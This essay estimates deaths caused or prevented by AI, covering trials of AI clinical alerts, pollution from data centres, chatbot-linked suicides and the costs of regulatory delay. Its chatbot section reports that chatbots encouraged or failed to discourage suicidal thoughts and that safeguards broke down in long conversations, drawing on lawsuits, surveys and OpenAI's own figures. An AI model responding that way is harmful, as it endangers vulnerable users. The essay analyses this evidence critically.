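Unlike Waymo, a hospital can decide by chance who gets the technology. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. An AI system read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, it warned the doctor when the risk was high.

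Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference amounts to one death prevented for about every 140 patients, or 50 to 60 deaths in the whole trial. The hazard ratio, which for risks this low is almost the same as a rate ratio, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). At the favourable end of that interval, the tool would prevent one death for every 78 patients, and at the other end, one for every 2,300.

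The benefit was concentrated among patients whose electrocardiograms the AI rated as high-risk, as it should be if the warnings helped, and those patients received more intensive care. This makes the result more believable, although a secondary result weakens it slightly. Deaths from heart disease in that group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. A warning message is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, so luck probably contributed to that figure and perhaps to the overall one.

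A larger American trial found a bigger effect. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. Their software analyses how often nurses check a patient and what they write down, rather than looking for a particular disease. The theory is that nurses watch patients more closely when they are worried, sometimes before the vital signs change. The risk of death was 36% lower in units that used the software (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53 to 0.78), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common. If 2% of patients would otherwise have died, that is about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. Such a large effect would be remarkable for a warning system, and the trial needs repeating in other hospitals.

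Even a good trial of an AI alert doesn't necessarily show that the AI caused the benefit. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues introduced alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% (RR 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Part of the benefit of an AI alert may therefore come from having any alert, and a trial that compares an AI alert with no alert can't show how much the AI added.

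### Sepsis alerts without randomisation

Most hospitals that adopt an AI sepsis alert only compare deaths before and after switching it on. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues made this comparison for 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the in-hospital death rate had fallen by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%.

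Anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed, and the earlier period included part of the COVID-19 pandemic. An alert can also change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 people with sepsis and 11 of them die. An alert then finds 20 milder cases that doctors used to miss, all of whom would have recovered without it. Now 11 of 120 die, and mortality has dropped from 11% to 9.2%, though the alert saved nobody. The drop is almost as large as the one in San Diego, although there is no evidence that extra diagnoses caused that one. Comparing deaths among all patients, whatever their diagnosis, avoids this problem.

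In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) compared only patients who had an alert. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may respond slowly when a case is confusing or the ward is overwhelmed, and either could itself raise the risk of death. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they couldn't adjust for everything the staff knew.

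### Better diagnosis without fewer deaths

A correct diagnosis saves a life only if the doctor learns something new from it and changes the treatment as a result, and the earlier treatment works better than the later one would have.

In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women when AI helped to read the scans, 29% more than the 262 found among a similar number when it didn't. The AI would have prevented far fewer than 76 deaths, because some of the 76 extra cancers would have grown too slowly to cause harm, and doctors would have found others in time anyway. If a quarter of the extra cancers were harmless and earlier detection saved one in ten of the other women, the AI would have prevented about six deaths over many years, far too few for a trial of 100,000 women to detect.

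In later results from the same trial, 82 cancers appeared between screening rounds with AI and 93 without it. Cancers that appear between rounds tend to be the dangerous ones. The difference favours AI but could easily be due to chance.

### When hospitals adopt the tool

A tool's effect often shrinks when hospitals outside the trial start using it. Early trials with impressive results attract the most attention, and some of those results were due to luck. The software may also work less well on different patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large maker of medical records software, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff who see that many false alarms learn to ignore them. A warning also achieves little if a dying patient needs an intensive-care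 bed and none is free.

The effect can also be larger in wider use than in a trial. Doctors in a trial's control group may pick up habits from colleagues who see the alerts, so the trial understates the benefit. A hospital with few specialists at night may gain more from an automatic reading than a well-staffed teaching hospital.

To see what this does to a national estimate, suppose that the imaginary country of 10 million people wants to adopt the Taiwanese system. Each year, one million of its patients have an electrocardiogram in hospital. Nobody uses the tool yet, so recorded deaths are already the counterfactual, and the formula is:

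deaths averted = patients × risk of death × (1 − RR)

| Assumption added | Deaths averted per year | Using the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient is like those in the trial (4.3% die within 90 days) | 7,310 | 430–12,900 |
| The country's patients are less ill (2% die) | 3,400 | 200–6,000 |
| Hospitals with half of the patients adopt it | 1,700 | 100–3,000 |
| The effect is a third smaller because doctors act on fewer alerts | 1,133 | 67–2,000 |

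The first row looks suspicious because it would mean that a single alert prevented 7% of all deaths in the country. Only the 4.3% and the hazard ratio come from the trial, and the other numbers are guesses that would need to be replaced with data. The table also counts people more than once if they return to hospital several times a year, as many of the sickest do, and some of the deaths it counts as averted may have been postponed by only a few weeks.

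The top of the last range is still 30 times the bottom, even before allowing for errors in the three added assumptions.

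## Deaths attributed to pollution from data centres

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to live downwind of a power station, so they use a chain of calculations to estimate the deaths caused by data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate in *The Unpaid Toll*. In the latest version of the paper, now called *Health-Informed Computing*, they estimate that American data centres caused about 433 deaths in 2023. They project 1,262 deaths in 2028 if demand for computing grows quickly, with a total health cost of $20.9 billion that year.

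### From electricity to deaths

Han and colleagues start their calculation with data centres' electricity use, which they take from a 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The report estimated that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total, and forecast that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%.

Han and colleagues divide this electricity among 14 regions of the grid. If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, the researchers attribute to them 5% of the emissions from every power station there. They then add emissions from data centres' backup diesel generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia, the actual figure for 2023 was about 7%. The generators account for 32 of the 433 deaths.

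The emissions go into COBRA, a model that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built for quick screening estimates. It contains a table of how much pollution from each place reaches each county. The pollutant that matters most is PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, some of which are small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. Power stations emit some of these particles directly. Others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind.

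The standard formula for turning a rise in PM2.5 into deaths is:

deaths = baseline death rate × population × (1 − exp(−β × Δconcentration))

The part in brackets is the attributable fraction when everyone is exposed. β measures how steeply the death rate rises with each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. COBRA uses two values, 0.00639 and 0.01133, which imply that a rise of ten micrograms per cubic metre increases the death rate by 6.6% and 12% respectively.

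Data centres add far less than ten micrograms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, calculated that their grid electricity added 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms to annual averages in 2023. In the imaginary country of 10 million people and 100,000 deaths a year, that would cause these deaths:

| Added PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic metre) | Deaths a year, β = 0.00639 | Deaths a year, β = 0.01133 |
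|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 57 |
| 0.08 | 51 | 91 |

For such small increases the formula is practically a straight line, so doubling the electricity doubles the deaths. The range Han and colleagues give for 2028, 947 to 1,576 deaths, comes from the two values of β and leaves out every other source of error in the chain.

The last step is to put a monetary value on the deaths. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. They usually use the same value for everyone, however many years of life are lost. The total cost estimated by Han and colleagues works out at $16.6 million per death, but it also includes the cost of asthma and other illness.

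Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that data centres did $24.6 billion of environmental damage in 2025. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of this and air pollution for $4.59 billion, or about 460 deaths at Muller's value of $10 million per death. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the full $24.6 billion as the cost of premature deaths.

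### Which data centres?

The forecasts of 705 and 1,262 deaths for 2028 differ because the first assumes that data centres will use 325 TWh of electricity and the second assumes 580 TWh. Newer forecasts of electricity use vary no less. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, cite a range of 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity by 2030. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, added up the electricity use of every announced site and got 2,086 TWh in 2030, which they treat as an outer limit because companies will never build many of the sites.

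Even the present electricity consumption of data centres is uncertain. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) had figures for the reported power capacity of about 67% of data centres, but no data on how much of that capacity any of them actually used.

All these totals also include data centres that store email, process payments and stream films. Muller attributes 20% of the electricity to cryptocurrency mining and, based on a 2025 report, 15% to AI. At that share, AI would account for about 65 of the 433 deaths in 2023. The 15% is probably out of date, and AI is driving much of the growth. If AI were also responsible for the whole increase after 2023, it would account for about 890 of the 1,262 deaths in 2028, so attributing all 1,262 to AI would be wrong even if the model is right.

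### Which power stations?

Giving data centres an average share of a region's emissions is simple, but it doesn't show what would happen without them. Suppose a region generates 60 TWh a year from nuclear and wind power and 40 TWh from coal, and the coal causes 400 deaths. Data centres use 5 TWh, so their average share is 5% of the deaths, or 20. But if they closed, the grid's operators would probably keep the reactors and wind farms running and burn less coal. Cutting coal by 5 TWh would prevent 50 deaths. In a region where operators would turn down a modern gas plant instead, closing the data centres could prevent fewer deaths than their average share.

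Chen and colleagues modelled which power plants would supply the extra demand. They estimated 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from particles and 137 from ozone, with coal plants in the Midwest contributing heavily. Han and colleagues attribute 401 deaths to grid electricity in the same year. The two studies also use different models of how pollution spreads, so the choice of power plants may not explain the whole gap.

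The marginal method is better for estimating what would happen if data centres switched off this year than what the grid would look like if nobody had built them. Han and colleagues note that demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of some coal plants. If a plant stays open only because of data centres, all the deaths from its pollution should be attributed to them, including those from electricity it sells to other customers. If it would have stayed open anyway, only the deaths from the extra coal it burns for data centres count. Nobody can observe which plants would have closed without data centres.

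COBRA's emissions data are also old. Its figures for 2023 and 2028 are projections from a 2016 inventory that includes regulations only up to May 2018. Muller improved on this by using measured 2025 emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

The estimated health cost of the same computing depends on where it is done. Han and colleagues calculated that training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 30 gigawatt-hours, would have a health cost of $0.23 million in Oregon and $2.51 million in Iowa. At their 2023 cost per death, that is roughly one death for every 67 training runs in Oregon, or one for every six in Iowa.

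### How good is the evidence on fine particles?

The values of β come from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air. This step is much more reliable than the *Lancet* regression on aid. Cavalcanti and colleagues had data on 133 countries, while the largest American cohorts have hundreds of thousands of people or more, and some include data on each person's smoking, weight and education. Nearly every death in the United States is registered, so researchers don't have to estimate deaths with a model. Large power stations also report their hourly emissions.

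Two early cohort studies, the Harvard Six Cities study and the American Cancer Society study, linked fine particles to deaths. In 2000 an independent team working for the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, reanalysed the original data from both studies and got almost the same results. Later follow-ups and other cohorts have also found the link.

They agree less about the size of the effect. When Muller switched to a steeper relationship, total damage rose from $24.6 billion to $30.7 billion. Only the air-pollution part of the total depends on that choice, so that part must have more than doubled, to about $10.7 billion. A cohort study can adjust for smoking and income, but because people choose where to live, it can't rule out every other difference between residents of clean and polluted places.

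It is also uncertain whether the formula holds where the air is already fairly clean. The American limit for annual PM2.5 is 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and the World Health Organization recommends no more than 5. The EPA has long assumed that there is no safe threshold. If there were a threshold at 5 micrograms, the formula would still hold for a county at 7, but a small increase in a county at 4 would kill nobody. However, the blogger Andy Masley, who reviewed the subject at length, notes that each extra microgram seems to do more harm in clean air than in dirty air. If so, a formula based partly on data from dirtier air would understate deaths.

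The pollution estimates have an important weakness compared with the aid estimates, which is that nobody will ever be able to check them against recorded deaths. About three million Americans die each year, so 433 deaths is one in every 7,000, and an ordinary flu season changes the annual number of deaths by far more. Surveys in countries that lost most of their aid could at least test the *Lancet* model.

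Masley thinks the paper by Han and colleagues is "easy to misread" and doesn't expect data centres to become a significant national air-quality problem. By his figures, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so the projected 1,262 deaths would be about 1.5% of the total. Han and colleagues also call the national impact "modest", putting it at 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in power stations, factories and buildings in 2023, rising to 3.5% in the high forecast for 2028. They are more concerned about where the harm falls. In the worst-affected county the health cost per household is seven times the national average, and several of the worst counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants supply data centres in Virginia.

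### Turbines beside the data centre

Some companies generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This removes the uncertainty about which power station supplies the site. In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. By July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest American nuclear reactor.

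Qiang and colleagues found from satellite readings that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half between April and July 2026, compared with a baseline from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in any year since 2020. The pollution grew as turbines arrived, spread downwind and built up on still days. Two nearby power stations could not account for the increase, because they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

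The satellite data confirm that the turbines pollute the air, but they can't be used to count deaths. To estimate those, Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' emissions from engineering data and ran them through air-quality models. They estimated 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 with β from a more recent cohort. These estimates cover only the particles that form from nitrogen oxides, and leave out ozone, childhood asthma and particles that the turbines emit directly. Half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres from the turbines.

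Per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as the grid's. But some of the region's grid electricity comes from coal, and once Qiang and colleagues included sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines and the grid did about equal damage in their main model. The turbines kill several people a year compared with having no data centre, but they may cause no more deaths overall than running the same data centre on grid power would, though they harm different people. A catalytic filter, which some of the turbines already have, would make them cleaner than the grid. Fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

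A similar estimate started a dispute in Virginia. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution* reported that a gas-powered data centre called Vantage VA2 could cause 17 to 33 deaths over five years if it emitted the maximum its permit allowed. The state regulator responded with a technical critique, Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). The council replied that the regulator had assessed whether the site complied with the rules, while its own study had estimated how legal emissions would affect people's health. The distinction is fair, because if pollution has no safe threshold, a site can obey every limit and still cause deaths. But the council's figure is best read as an upper limit, since it assumes the maximum permitted emissions. According to a news story summarised in Society of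 Environmental Journalists' *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns*, the regulator's staff had rushed to find flaws in the study before the council publicised it.

### The EPA stops pricing the benefits

For decades the EPA used this chain in its cost-benefit analyses. On 12 January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The change came with a new rule that, according to GBH (2026), weakened pollution limits for gas turbines.

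The EPA argued that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen so much. It said it would keep counting tonnes of emissions and would return to dollar values once it trusted the models. A spokesperson told Axios that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But the turbine rule had no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch.

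Jacobo (2026) reported in *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* that health experts and environmental groups warned the change could harm Americans' health. Economists and policy researchers criticised the reasoning. Kip Viscusi, who helped to develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Planet Detroit that assigning a value of zero to expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Harvard's Salata Institute pointed out that tonnes of emissions reveal almost nothing about health without an estimate of who breathes them. Resources for the Future objected in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency would now count only what a rule costs companies.

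The EPA has a point that these estimates are imprecise. The choice among reasonable values of β can by itself double an estimate, and published ranges usually leave out the uncertainty about power stations and demand. But this is a reason to publish a wider range rather than to leave the benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero, and the cohort studies give little reason to believe it is zero.

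Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting a catalytic filter to a new turbine costs $13,100 to $14,300 for each tonne of nitrogen oxides it removes, and that over 30 years the health benefits are worth about one and a half times the cost. An analysis that leaves out those benefits would list only the cost. Outside researchers can still estimate the deaths, but without an official figure, regulators and companies will find it easier to dismiss their estimates as the work of campaigners. A proposed federal rule on mobile turbines went to the White House for review in October 2026.

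## Chatbots and suicide

The people whose deaths are attributed to chatbots can be named, and there are often transcripts of their conversations, whereas nobody can identify a person killed by a data centre's electricity. The total number of deaths is still no easier to estimate. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave an interviewer a rough calculation. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and still killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported.

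His formula is:

deaths among users = all suicides × share of people who use ChatGPT

The inputs are reasonable. The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 suicides a year is about 13,800 a week, and ChatGPT's weekly audience at the time was roughly 800 million, or about a tenth of the world's population. But the formula assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and its total of 1,500 includes people who used ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes. The formula would give the same total for any product used by a tenth of the world, such as a brand of phone.

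The calculation therefore says nothing about deaths caused or prevented. The same 1,500 deaths are compatible with very different effects:

| If ChatGPT | Weekly deaths among the same people without it | Effect per week |
|---|---|---|
| raises users' risk by 5% | 1,429 | 71 deaths caused |
| has no effect | 1,500 | none |
| lowers users' risk by 5% | 1,579 | 79 deaths averted |

Over a year, the first row amounts to about 3,700 deaths caused, and the last row to about 4,100 deaths averted. Altman's remark is true of the 1,500 people he counted, because they all died, but his count excludes anyone whom a conversation kept alive.

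### What OpenAI has published

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer calculated that the first figure amounted to 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the same percentage of them would be more than 1.35 million people.

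OpenAI arrived at the 0.15% by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations with the help of clinicians, then running a detection system over real traffic. It called the result an "initial analysis" and warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If 1,000 of every million users expressed suicidal intent in a week, and the system caught 900 of them but wrongly flagged 600 of the other 999,000, OpenAI would report 0.15%, and two-fifths of the users it counted would have been flagged wrongly.

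The figure is also dated. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described new safeguards in May but gave no updated share of users. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, still used the old figure in August.

The 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT attracts or creates unusually suicidal users. If the system flagged different people each week, it would flag 7.8% of users in a year, and the true share must be lower because many people are flagged in more than one week. For comparison, 5.2% of American adults, or 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*. The comparison is loose because the ChatGPT figure covers suicidal planning and the figure for adults covers suicidal thoughts. In the terms used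 for foreign aid, OpenAI has published a measure of exposure, but an effect size is still missing.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots respond badly, to get closer to measuring harm. It applies the 0.15% to all the main chatbots and estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with them about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. By these figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, while their number rose by two-thirds.

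The fall in the share is plausible, but the totals are probably much too high. The researchers took their rates of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not try to subtract the harm that chatbots prevent, as a full analysis would.

### What lawsuits and case reports establish

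Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach", according to PolitiFact. Plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits that November claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental illness, Fortune (2025) reported. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covers a Canadian case from June. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, though a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

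The transcripts record what the chatbot wrote, how long the conversations went on and whether it pointed the person towards help. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its software sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager, the company may have failed in a duty regardless of how chatbots affect the national suicide rate.

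A transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The same NPR report describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told her therapist, who could have stepped in. She might also have told nobody, in which case her conversations with ChatGPT were the only chance to persuade her to get help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI in distress, cites earlier research linking suicidal thoughts to the feeling of being a burden on others. That feeling could lead a person to confide in a chatbot, and could also have kept them silent if they didn't have one.

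Case reports are also a poor guide to how often such deaths happen. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 news articles from September 2025 to January 2026, describing 36 separate cases. Of the 45 articles for which they could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical records were the main evidence in one. Only four of the 71 articles raised any alternative explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's history of mental illness.

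Families sue over deaths, so lawsuits don't reveal conversations that went well. The researchers also had to search for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide" because they were reviewing reported harms, so they could not have found people whom a chatbot had helped. Many distressing transcripts would exist even if ChatGPT had never caused a death. If one in ten of the 1,500 people a week in Altman's calculation had discussed suicide with it, there would be 150 such transcripts a week, or nearly 8,000 a year. But the 36 cases aren't an upper limit, because many families will never see the conversations.

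### Trials, surveys and tests

Some randomised trials suggest that chatbots can make people feel better. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial in which one group used a chatbot designed around a form of brief therapy, another used ChatGPT, and a third got nothing. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with the third. Since the third group knew it was getting nothing, some of the benefit may have come from the chatbot users expecting to improve.

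*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a trial in which 160 people used one of two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot for two weeks, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. The researchers measured safety and user experience, and did not follow up with participants afterwards. Chung and colleagues cite a review that pooled trials of this kind. It found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety, but also that the trials had not systematically assessed harm.

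In a less reassuring survey of 3,466 American adolescents, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These answers are self-reported, and some may describe role-play or a clumsy reply. But even if only a tenth of the self-harm reports are accurate, chatbots encouraged more than one in a hundred of the adolescents surveyed to harm themselves.

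Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI carried out a study that produced troubling findings about heavy users, according to an article republished by the MIT Media Lab. Employees said some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Heavy use is also hard to interpret, because people who are already lonely or distressed may spend more time talking to a chatbot.

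Many researchers test the chatbots instead of following their users. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, compared chatbots' responses through software connections with their responses in the apps the public uses. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user turns down a suggestion to seek help. OpenAI trains its models to give people the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which anyone can call or text at any hour. In its automated tests, 91% of responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm met its standards after the October 2025 update, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated such answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

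None of this work measured deaths, and the trials were far too small to do so. At the American rate of 14.2 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to repeat the Woebot trial more than a thousand times to expect a single death. A trial that recruited only people at high risk would still have to be very large. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. Even if all of them had been among the 13.2 million adults who report serious suicidal thoughts, the yearly risk in that group would be one in 270. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths, researchers would have to follow about 190,000 such people for a year, half with the chatbot and half without.

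Symptoms are easier to measure than suicides, but they are an uncertain substitute. Better breast screening finds more cancers but does not prevent a death for each extra cancer found. Similarly, a chatbot could improve the mood of many mildly depressed people without helping the few who are most likely to die by suicide.

### Why national totals can't settle it

If nothing else changed as chatbots spread, a 1% rise or fall in suicides caused by chatbots might just be detectable in the yearly total with careful analysis. If each death is independent of the others, a yearly count of N deaths varies by about √N through chance alone. For 49,000 deaths, that is about 220, or 0.45%. A 1% change would be 490 deaths, a little more than twice the chance variation.

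But the real rate moves much more than that. It rose by 5% between 2020 and 2022, equivalent to about 2,400 deaths a year, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period. Between 2000 and 2018 it rose by 37%, an average of 1.8% a year. Nobody can predict these movements well enough to say what the total for 2025 would have been without chatbots, so an effect of 490 deaths would not be detectable. It would still be larger than the 433 deaths that Han and colleagues attributed to American data centres in 2023.

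National totals can rule out only very large effects. If chatbots had raised suicides by 20%, there would be nearly 10,000 extra deaths a year, and somebody would have noticed. A smaller effect might show up if it fell mostly on one group. In an age group with 2,500 suicides a year, chance variation is 50 deaths, or 2%, which is a larger percentage than for the whole country. But if all 490 extra deaths were in that group, its total would rise by a fifth.

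Totals also show only the net effect. If chatbots caused 1,000 deaths and prevented 1,000 others, the total would be the same as without them. Knowing about both effects would matter a great deal to chatbot designers, because better safeguards might prevent the deaths chatbots cause without losing the lives they save. Comparing people who lose access to chatbots during an outage or ban with people who keep it would be better than comparing one year with the next.

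### Linking conversations to death records

OpenAI has records of who used ChatGPT, when, and which version of the model they talked to. Death registers record who died and how. Matching these records would replace Altman's guess with a count of suicides among users, and would show whether the 0.15% are at much higher risk than other people.

It could also reveal effects too small to see in national totals. Suppose that OpenAI's system flags a million Americans in a year, and that half of them used one version of the model and half used another. If 1,000 people in the first half die by suicide and 1,100 in the second, the difference is a little over twice what chance would usually produce (about 46). That is fairly good evidence that the second version is worse, as long as users did not choose their own version. The same 100 deaths would be 0.2% of the national total.

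Other comparisons of linked records could mislead badly. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide would have a far higher death rate than people who don't, even if every conversation helped, because they were already in danger. Using death records or a larger sample can't remove this bias.

Matching suicides to chatbot accounts is difficult in practice. The US registry of violent deaths has details of each suicide, but researchers can use it only under a restricted agreement. It includes the county and date of death but no names, according to *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025), so nobody could match it reliably to a ChatGPT account. Researchers can search another federal database, the National Death Index, by name and date of birth, but a chatbot account may hold little more than an email address. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*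 (2026) presents usage data only in aggregate. ChatGPT now makes notes about earlier signs of danger, but OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and may have deleted them by the time a death reaches the registry.

The privacy problem is harder. People wrote things in these conversations that they had told nobody else, and matching them would attach a real name to a record of suicidal thoughts. If that record leaked, someone could lose a job or custody of a child. OpenAI could reduce the danger by sending scrambled identifiers to an independent body, which would do the matching and release only totals. Even totals can identify someone in a small county where only one person died that month.

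Researchers could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people in crisis are poorly placed to decide. Some users might also stop confiding in the chatbot once they knew about the study, which could harm them if those conversations had been helping. It would be easier to start with a supervised service. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied a mental health chatbot with a procedure for passing users at risk to human clinicians. Such a service could ask for consent when people enrol, before any crisis. It would have far fewer users than ChatGPT, though, and they would probably be better looked after.

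## Lives lost or saved by AI laws and delays

Slowing AI down could kill people by delaying something that would have saved them, but their families would have no transcript as evidence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the preventable deaths "a form of murder", but he gave no number. People who want AI to slow down reply that haste could kill far more, through an epidemic started with AI's help or a loss of control over AI. Both sides are comparing possible futures, so there are no recorded deaths to count yet.

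### The drug-approval precedent

Critics of American drug regulation have long made Andreessen's argument. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe deformities in babies, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. According to the economics website Econlib, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1974 that the law had cut the number of effective new drugs from 43 a year in the decade before it to 16 a year in the decade after. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, blame the law for "six decades of lost lives".

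Regulators have a reason to be too slow, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the people who die when a good one is delayed. However, Peltzman counted drugs rather than deaths, and he had to assume that companies would have kept inventing drugs at the old pace without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested that assumption by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the decline would have been the same in both countries without the American law, the law explains a twofold drop, and something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, explains the rest.

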